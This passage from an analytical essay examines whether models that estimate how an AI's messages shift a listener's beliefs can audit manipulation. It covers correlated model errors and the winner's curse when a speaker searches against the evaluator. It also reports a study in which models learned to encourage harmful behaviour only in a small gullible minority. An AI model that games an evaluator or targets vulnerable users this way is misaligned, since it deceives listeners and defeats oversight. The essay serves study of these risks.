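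A company accused of manipulation could exploit this freedom by trying 252 versions of a listener model and reporting one that clears it. Cummins recommends that researchers specify their method and standard of accuracy in advance, and show how the result varies across reasonable alternatives. A regulator could require the same of companies.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

When several models give the same verdict, it is reasonable to trust it if they make mistakes independently. Suppose each of five models has a 20% chance of wrongly flagging a message. If their mistakes are independent, all five wrongly flag it only about 3 times in 10,000. But if 15 of those 20 percentage points come from a flaw that all five share, they all wrongly flag it about 15% of the time.

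Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models. The most capable models may therefore be a poor check on one another.

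In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts from older models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about real events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation comes from scoring forecasts against yes-or-no outcomes, because every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction when something unlikely happens. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly notes that unrelated models will agree more than expected if they all fail on the hard questions.

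The cause of a shared error matters little to the evaluator, since averaging can't remove it either way. The average of k models with the same typical error e has a typical error of

e√((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

With e = 0.16 and r = 0.77, averaging three models reduces the error only to about 0.15, compared with 0.11 if r were 0.20. By the earlier formula, two models at r = 0.77 typically differ by 0.11, although each is typically off by 0.16. Anyone who used the gap between them to estimate their error would therefore be too confident.

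Simulators of belief change also share faults. On the ChangeMyView posts, the language models agreed with one another more than with the people they were simulating. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on topics such as a universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments. Six language models then simulated each person's final view from that person's profile and starting view, with average errors of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. In all six models, the simulated views changed more often than people's real views did, and by smaller amounts. None of the models could predict which comments people would find convincing. A panel of these models might agree that a message had changed the homeowner's view slightly, when a real person's view would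 more likely have stayed the same or changed a lot.

Another shared fault is agreeableness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people dealing with a customer service agent. The simulators were generally too cooperative and rated the service more favorably than the people did.

Models also tend to agree more about the direction of an effect than about its size. Zhu and colleagues had three recent models simulate drivers using a car assistant. In all three, drivers who volunteered their preferences got better service when canceling a stop, but the estimated benefit ranged from 18 to 44 percentage points. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) concludes that agreement on direction isn't enough to validate a simulator. Nor is it enough to apply a rule with a threshold of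 0.20, because the result depends on the size of the effect.

Human data can reduce shared errors more effectively than another language model can. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses people's real answers to other questions to correct their digital twins. The method learns how the twins' answers to different questions are related, then applies that pattern to the real answers. In a test with movie ratings, it raised the correlation between predicted and real ratings from 0.35 to 0.52. Adding the same real ratings to the twins' prompts raised it only to 0.41. The method could help estimate what the homeowner believes about heat pumps from her views on solar panels, if the twins' answers on the two subjects are related in the same way as people's.

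### When the speaker chooses the message

A speaker that can consult the evaluator before replying can also draft many messages and send the one with the lowest estimated shift. Suppose it drafts 100 replies to the homeowner, each of which would actually shift her belief by 0.30 and so break the rule. The evaluator's estimates are right on average, but their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Any single reply has only a 2.3% chance of getting an estimate below 0.20, but there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 will.

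On average, the evaluator understates the shift of the chosen reply by

0.05 × κ_K

where κ_K is the average value of the largest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws it is about 2.51, so the evaluator understates the shift by about 0.125 and reports 0.175 for a reply whose true shift is 0.30.

| Replies drafted | Average understatement for the chosen reply | Chance that at least one reply passes |
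|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 9% |
| 16 | 0.09 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.125 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | Almost 100% |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, observed it in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best on a small test. The final score exceeded the model's real accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

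Their analysis also shows that the speaker can exploit only errors that differ between replies. If the evaluator overestimates the homeowner's belief under silence, it understates the shift of all 100 replies equally, and choosing among them doesn't make this error worse. If the true shifts also differ, the chosen reply tends to be gentler than most of the others. Suppose the true shifts vary around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The chosen reply then has an estimated shift of about 0.12 on average, but its true shift averages about 0.21, which is slightly over the limit.

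The evaluator can allow for the selection with a safety margin. To keep the chance of passing any of the 100 bad replies at 5%, it would have to reject every estimate above about 0.14. It would then also reject almost a quarter of replies with a true shift of 0.10, which are well within the rule. If the bad replies had true shifts only just above 0.20, the cutoff would have to fall to about 0.04, and the evaluator would reject about 90% of those acceptable replies. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a correction that adapts to how much bias the selection causes. But a regulator who sees only the message the speaker sent may not know how many others the speaker drafted.

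Another option is to re-estimate the chosen reply's shift on new data. When Hu and Tang tested the final instructions on 64 fresh questions, the average bias disappeared, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A second listener model is a weaker check. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove that the bias can be arbitrarily large even when the models are accurate, the data come from a randomized trial, and a separate model does the final evaluation. Selection can favor unusual cases where both models make the same mistake. They also simulated assigning refugees to cities, with the simulation designed so that no method could beat random assignment, and standard model-based evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60%. For an evaluator of messages, the safest check is to try the chosen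 kind of message on real people.

### What to do with a divided verdict

The evaluator still needs a rule for cases in which its models disagree. With estimates of 0.30 and 0.05 for the homeowner and a limit of 0.20, the main options work out as follows:

| Rule | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average the models | 0.175, so the message passes | The result depends on which models are included |
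| Take the worst case | 0.30, so the rule flags it | It blocks useful messages |
| Report an interval | 0.05 to 0.30 | Someone else has to decide |
| Abstain | No verdict | Disputed messages go unchecked |
| Judge by an average listener | Depends on people in general | It misses effects particular to her |

Averaging is simple, and it can work well. In Cummins's study of the two questionnaires, the average over all combinations was 0.21, close to the human figure of 0.26, even though many of the individual results were far off. But if someone adds a slightly modified copy of Model A, the average rises to about 0.22 and the message now breaks the rule, although nobody has learned anything about the homeowner.

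A more careful rule weighs the two possible mistakes. If missing a manipulative message is three times as bad as flagging an innocent one, the evaluator should flag the message whenever the probability that Model A is right exceeds one in four. The evaluator can't get that probability from the records, because both models fit them equally well, so it has to come from other evidence or from judgment.

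A worst-case rule errs on the side of protecting the listener, but it gets stricter as models are added, because a new model can raise the highest estimate but never lower it. For example, a message might have a true shift of 0.15, well within the limit. If ten models estimate it with independent errors of the usual 0.05, the highest estimate will average about 0.23, so the rule will usually flag the message.

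This rule can seriously restrict useful speech. Suppose a man describes his chest pain to an AI system, which tells him that he may be having a heart attack and should call an ambulance. He now puts the probability of a heart attack at 0.60. One model predicts that he would have put it at 0.50 without the reply, and another predicts 0.10. The worst-case shift is 0.50, so the rule blocks advice that might save his life. A speaker can be sure of satisfying such a rule only by telling people what they would have believed anyway.

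With the full-information baseline, a worst-case rule might forbid every reply, and even saying nothing. If one model estimates the homeowner's fully informed belief at 0.50 and another at 0.95, no belief is within 0.20 of both. The opposite rule flags a message only if every model does. It protects speakers from a single faulty model but leaves listeners unprotected whenever even one model underestimates the effect.

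Reporting the range of results from different models is more honest than giving a single number, but the correct answer may lie outside that range if all the models share an error. The width of the range also depends on how many models the evaluator tries and how different they are, so a company could make its results look precise by using three closely related models.

The evaluator could also abstain whenever its models fall on opposite sides of the limit. This might happen often. If true shifts are spread evenly between 0 and 0.40, and two models typically differ by 0.11, they will disagree in roughly one case in five. Somebody must then decide whether those messages go out. If they do, a speaker can escape judgment by finding messages on which the models disagree, and these are likely to include unfamiliar forms of influence. If they don't, abstaining becomes another way to block useful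 speech. Abstaining makes most sense when it leads to a further step, such as a small trial with real people.

European consumer law avoids predicting the individual. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the test is generally how a practice would affect an average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". If a business targets a particular group, the test uses an average member of that group. The directive also gives special protection to groups that are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, if the business could reasonably have foreseen the effect on them. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act start from a similar average individual.

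This standard makes the evaluator's task much easier, because it no longer needs to know what the homeowner would have read that week or whether she would have met her neighbor. Researchers can also test many of its predictions with randomized trials. But the average consumer is a legal standard, not a statistical average, and under the directive courts must use their own judgment about how such a person would typically react. In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even this consumer's decisions. Even if a listener model can predict how people react, a court still has to decide how much care it can reasonably expect of them.

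An average also hides effects on a minority. Suppose a message shifts the beliefs of one listener in ten by 0.50 and has no effect on the rest. The average shift is 0.05, so the message passes easily. If the speaker then sends it only to the people it affects, a regulator could judge it by its effect on the average member of this targeted group, but the regulator would have to be able to say who belongs to the group. If the speaker picked its listeners using thousands of personal details, there may be no simple description of them that a court could use.

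## Whether the ability to audit influence is the ability to manipulate

A speaker that can consult the evaluator could use it to find replies that stay under the limit, or to find the reply that would change the homeowner's mind the most. For any message m, the evaluator estimates B_i(m) − B_i(b). Her belief under silence, B_i(b), is the same for every reply, so the reply with the highest B_i(m) produces the largest upward shift. A program could draft thousands of replies, score them with the unmodified evaluator, and send the one with the highest score.

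The same search could also help her. If the program looked for the reply that would leave her closest to her fully informed belief of 0.85, it might find an unusually clear explanation. It might also find a lie that leaves her at 0.85, because the search ranks replies only by the belief they produce.

### AI that doesn't model people

To avoid the problem, Yudkowsky proposed a "behaviorist genie", an advanced AI that understands objects and technology but models minds only in ways its designers have approved. The name alludes to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided discussing people's inner mental lives. One aim was to keep the AI from manipulating its programmers and users. The proposal's page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, describes the restriction as severe because it would block many obvious ways of teaching an AI what people want. Designers would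 also need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI was modeling a person, even indirectly.

In a comment on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that developers would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also thought that if an AI became dangerous as soon as it thought about people, something was deeply wrong with it and would probably cause trouble in some other way.

Kumar and Garrabrant wrote in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." They feared that a bug could turn modelling into manipulation, and that models of people make an AI's work harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a transit system that looks good to human reviewers. If the AI knows only about transit, their approval is fairly strong evidence that the design is good. If it also knows what reviewers like, it may have fitted the design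 to their tastes. Kumar and Garrabrant didn't consider their arguments decisive, and acknowledged that it is hard to specify useful tasks without information about people.

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a later conversation in which Garrabrant explained what he meant by "close". His main concern was that people inspecting an AI's internal workings would struggle to tell whether it was modeling them or manipulating them. Rohin Shah of DeepMind agreed that human modeling is harder to oversee, but was more optimistic about overseeing it. He argued that the amount of human modeling depends mostly on the task, with physics and engineering needing little and sales and marketing needing a lot. He also pointed out that a strict ban on human modeling would prevent people from giving feedback on how an AI reasons, because the AI learns about them from that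 feedback, and that this kind of oversight could make AI much safer.

An evaluator of influence is at the far end of Shah's scale, because its whole task is predicting people's beliefs. Its designers can avoid modeling the listener only in special cases, such as a factual question for which checking the message's accuracy is enough. Garrabrant's point also applies especially strongly, because the evaluator does the same calculation whether a regulator or a manipulator asks for B_i(m). Inspecting its internals therefore can't reveal the purpose. Overseers would have to look at who sends the queries and what they do with the answers.

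### Why steering needs less accuracy

An evaluator can be good enough to find the most persuasive reply and still be too inaccurate to judge any of them. Suppose a model is exactly right about the homeowner's belief under silence, 0.50, but puts her belief 0.15 too high after every reply:

| Reply | True belief | Estimated belief | True shift | Estimated shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
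| B | 0.65 | 0.80 | +0.15 | +0.30 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.30 | +0.45 |

A speaker that wants to raise her confidence will correctly choose C, because the error is the same for all three replies. But a regulator who flags shifts above 0.20 will wrongly flag A and B. User drift can produce this kind of uniform error. A model that doubles every effect would also rank the replies correctly but make the audit unreliable.

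The estimated shift in the listener's belief is correct only if the model makes the same error in predicting her belief under silence as after the message, so that the errors cancel. If researchers measure her belief after the message instead of predicting it, the prediction for silence must be correct because there is no second error to cancel its error.

A speaker also benefits more from a mediocre model. Suppose the effects of possible replies on the homeowner follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of τ, and the model's predictions have a correlation of ρ with these effects. Choosing the best-looking of K replies then beats choosing at random by an average of

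ρ × τ × κ_K

where κ_K is again the average value of the largest of K standard normal draws. A model with a correlation of 0.20 therefore gives the speaker 20% of the gain that a perfect model would. For an evaluator estimating her belief under silence, a correlation of 0.20 barely reduces the typical error:

| Correlation | Share of the possible gain from steering | Reduction in the typical error of an audit |
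|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.59 | 59% | 19% |
| 0.97 | 97% | 76% |

Manipulation and auditing involve different correlations, since the speaker has to rank messages for one person and the evaluator has to distinguish between people. A model might be better at one task than the other. But the speaker gains in proportion to the correlation, while the evaluator gains little until the correlation is high.

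The two tasks also involve different causal questions. To choose a reply, the speaker has to predict the effect of an intervention, but judging how that reply affected the homeowner requires knowing the counterfactual, which is what the homeowner would otherwise have believed. The speaker can learn from its mistakes by watching whether its listeners sign contracts, while the evaluator never observes the counterfactual.

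In a 2022 recommender experiment by Carroll and colleagues, a learned model of users was good enough to train a manipulative recommender but not to audit one reliably. It wrongly gave good scores to two manipulative recommenders, including the one trained entirely on it.

Auditing has the advantage of dealing only with messages that speakers actually send, so researchers can test the evaluator on typical replies and correct its errors. The winner's curse also affects manipulators, since a search through thousands of possible messages often ends on unusual ones that nobody has tested the model on. A speaker that used the plain simulated listener of Moore and colleagues to search for messages might learn to repeat itself, since bare repetition strongly influenced that simulator. Moore and colleagues compare such false findings to reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a flaw in how it is scored.

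This limits how far a speaker can trust an untested search, but a speaker with many listeners can try messages on them and discard those that fail. Auditors also lose some of their advantage if speakers begin sending unusual messages, because the evaluator then has to judge the messages it has the least information about.

### What knowing the listener adds

An evaluator of individual influence has to know a lot about each listener. If that knowledge also makes a speaker much more persuasive, building the evaluator is riskier. Personal information makes a speaker more persuasive only if the most persuasive message differs from person to person. If reply C is the most persuasive for everyone, the speaker can choose it without knowing anything about the homeowner, although an auditor would still need to know what she would otherwise have believed.

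*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated social and political questions for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants' odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent were 81% higher with GPT-4 that had this information than with a human who lacked it. The odds were 22% higher than that baseline for GPT-4 without the information and 16% lower for humans with it, but both of those differences could easily be chance.

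That doesn't show that the information made GPT-4 more persuasive, which would require comparing its two versions directly. The paper originally reported a statistically significant difference between them, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew this result because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the information raised the odds by 49%, with a 95% interval from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. Each version had only 150 debates, too few to settle the question.

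Much larger experiments found a small benefit. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that tried to persuade them, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. They personalized the models in three ways: by adding the person's initial view and reasons to the prompt, by training the model on personal data, and by using personal data to choose among possible replies. On average, this added 0.43 points, and none of the methods added more than 1 point. Other changes mattered more:

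| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Personalizing the conversation | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies with a predictor of belief change, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to emphasize facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a predictor of belief change, open models | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

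The experiments with a predictor come closest to the worry about a searchable evaluator. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's view. At every turn, the speaker produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their replies were more alike (a smaller τ in the formula above), which left the predictor less to choose from.

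A predictor can make a speaker more persuasive, but most of the gain here came from knowing what persuades people in general. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so an auditor could catch some harmful influence by checking facts, without modeling anyone's beliefs.

These experiments don't show how much a superhuman predictor would gain from personal information. The models had people's initial views, their stated reasons and at most nine facts about their background and politics, which is much less than a two-hour interview or years of conversations would reveal.

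Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested a different kind of personal information, heart rate and pupil size. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 24 people each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. The chatbot received the person's data in half of the conversations, which the researchers kept secret until the first two conversations were over. When the chatbot had the data, people's opinions moved 0.57 points further toward its position on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07).

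The data may not have caused this. When the chatbot received the data, it was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and it asked fewer questions. Giving it somebody else's heart rate for comparison would have shown whether it mattered that the data came from the person it was talking to.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that donation appeals tailored to the wrong person consistently did worse than both correctly tailored and generic ones. Correct tailoring beat the generic message in only one of two studies. A wrong model of the listener can therefore make a speaker less persuasive than having no model, so errors about an individual don't always cancel out when a speaker tries to steer that person.

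### Choosing whom to mislead

Personal information may help a speaker more in choosing its listeners than in choosing its words. Moore and colleagues sorted 84 people into two groups by how their beliefs changed during a conversation. Beliefs moved toward the speaker's position by an average of 0.04 in one group of 44 people and 0.44 in the other group of 40. A sorting method like theirs will find groups in almost any data, but responses clearly varied widely. A speaker that could identify the more responsive people in advance could concentrate on them without tailoring its arguments.

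An earlier study by Williams and colleagues, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), showed how a language model might learn to do this. The researchers trained models to win approval from simulated users, some of whom approved when the model encouraged their harmful behavior, and the models learned to encourage it. Even when only 2% of users gave such feedback, a model learned to treat them differently while behaving normally with the rest.

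The prompts gave the models a large hint by describing these users as gullible. Micah Carroll, one of the researchers, later called this a poor design choice. He argued that the hint probably hadn't helped, since preliminary follow-up experiments suggested that without it the models could still identify such users and learned the harmful behavior slightly faster. All the feedback was simulated, so the study doesn't show how often real users would reward a model for misleading them.

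In this experiment, models learned whom to mislead by roughly distinguishing two kinds of user, without calculating anyone's belief. An audit of average effects could easily miss harm to such a small minority. Carroll reports that a standard test for sycophancy also found no increase in one of the mixed settings.

### Keeping the evaluator away from the speaker

Developers and regulators could try to limit steering while keeping the ability to audit. Most simply, a regulator could run the evaluator and withhold its scores from the speaker. The audit may then be less accurate, because the company that runs the speaker has user records that the regulator lacks. An evaluator built on the same company's language model could use those records more easily, but would be more likely to make the same errors as the speaker.

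Keeping the scores secret also doesn't prevent all selection. If the company revises the speaker after each failed audit, the version that finally passes may be one the evaluator misjudges. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization. They consider it less worrying than a search inside the system, which happens far more often.

A separate evaluator can also protect people without predicting their beliefs. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that highlights manipulative language and explains what hidden aims it may serve. They tested it on 488 people seeking advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. People who had the interface shifted their beliefs 78% less toward that objective. But the experiment had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether the warnings would also make people reject good advice. The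 approach audits influence without estimating what a listener would otherwise have believed, but in the Google DeepMind experiment, the number of manipulative tactics was a poor guide to how many people changed their minds.

The evaluator could instead report only whether a message breaks the rule. The regulator then couldn't distinguish a shift of 0.21 from one of 0.60, and the speaker could still use the verdicts to choose more influential replies. Suppose 100 possible replies would shift the homeowner's belief by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the evaluator makes no errors. With exact scores, the speaker could find a reply that shifts her belief by about 0.28. If the speaker learns only which replies exceed 0.20 and picks one of these at random, the average shift is about 0.23, so the verdicts still provide about 60% of the gain over an average reply that exact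 scores would.

Limiting the number of queries works better. By the formula above, a speaker that can check only 4 replies gets about a third of the gain it would get from checking 1,000. If the evaluator checks only the reply the speaker has already sent, the speaker can't use the verdict to choose among drafts of that reply. The speaker could still learn from the verdicts over many conversations, so the regulator should report only the totals.

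The regulator can estimate how often a speaker breaks the rule without checking every conversation. With accurate verdicts on a random sample of 400 conversations, it can estimate the rate to within about 5 percentage points. But it gives up information about most individuals and about rare targets. If the speaker misleads 2% of its users, the sample will include only about eight of them.

A more specialized evaluator could predict only what people believe when they get no answer. Once the homeowner reports that she is 80% confident, the audit needs only a prediction of what she would have believed without an answer. Developers could train this evaluator on people from whom they had randomly withheld answers. Because it takes no message as input, nobody could use it to search for a persuasive one, although it might still help a speaker choose whom to target.

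This evaluator would be less accurate because it would ignore how she reacted to the message, which is evidence about her. Suppose that, among similar people, beliefs without the message have a standard deviation of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.60 with beliefs after it. Ignoring her reaction would then raise the typical error from 0.16 to 0.20.

Regulators could instead allow only models that predict the average response of a group. Such models would be less accurate about the homeowner herself and about small minorities. The restriction would also do little to prevent steering if most persuasive power comes from knowing what works on people in general, as the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest. On current evidence, it would hinder individual audits more than manipulation. It would be more worthwhile if richer personal data turned out to make speakers much more persuasive.

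### Removing the reward for changing beliefs

Developers could also change what the speaker is trained to achieve. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for "delicate" parts of the world, such as political beliefs, where it is hard to say what we want and easy to do deliberate harm. During training, the AI is rewarded as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action.

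In one illustration of the idea, a simulated agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, so an ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. Under the new objective, training calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long way around. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent uses the short path.

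A company might reward the speaker whenever the homeowner signs an installation contract, which she does once her confidence reaches 0.70. The new objective would score each reply as if her confidence had stayed at 0.50, where it would have been if the speaker had said nothing, so the speaker would get no reward for persuading her.

The method and an audit both need an estimate of the same counterfactual belief, but the method's estimate can be much less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues show that even a rough estimate removes the incentive, provided it doesn't depend on what the AI does. If the developer wrongly used 0.65 instead of 0.50, the speaker would still gain nothing by changing the homeowner's belief, because no reply could change the number used in the calculation.

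The drawback is that the method doesn't measure how far her belief moved. It removes the incentive to influence her, but she can still be influenced. When the researchers applied it to a simulated recommender, users' preferences changed more slowly, with no meaningful loss in the accuracy of the recommendations. Preferences still changed, as they did even with random recommendations, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

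An adviser is supposed to change beliefs, but this objective removes the reward for informing the homeowner as well as the reward for misleading her. The developer would have to reward accuracy and clarity in some other way, such as by having experts check the replies.

### If nobody builds the evaluator

Without an evaluator, capable speakers could still do harm, and nobody would be measuring their effects. A language model that writes persuasively already has some implicit knowledge of how people react, even if nobody can easily extract it. The GPT-4o versions tested by Hackenburg and colleagues moved people's views by about 9 to 12 points without a separate predictor, and the models in the 2024 study learned to manipulate from approval alone.

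This reply is less convincing for weaker speakers, since a predictor made a small Llama model as persuasive as a much larger one. It is also less convincing if the evaluator has personal data that the speaker lacks. The check is useful only if the evaluator is accurate enough to support a verdict, and today's digital twins are not accurate enough for close judgments about individuals. A speaker, however, could benefit from much weaker predictions. For now, an evaluator of individuals that anyone could query might help manipulators more than auditors, though personalization has had only a small effect so far, which suggests that the help would be modest.

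Randomized trials can measure how much a speaker's actual messages change beliefs on average without a searchable model of each person, and the speaker can't query them about a new message. But the trial records could still be misused. The predictor that made the small Llama model more persuasive was trained on conversations in which researchers had measured people's beliefs, and a regulator's trials would produce the same kind of data. The regulator would therefore have to protect the records as carefully as it protects the evaluator.
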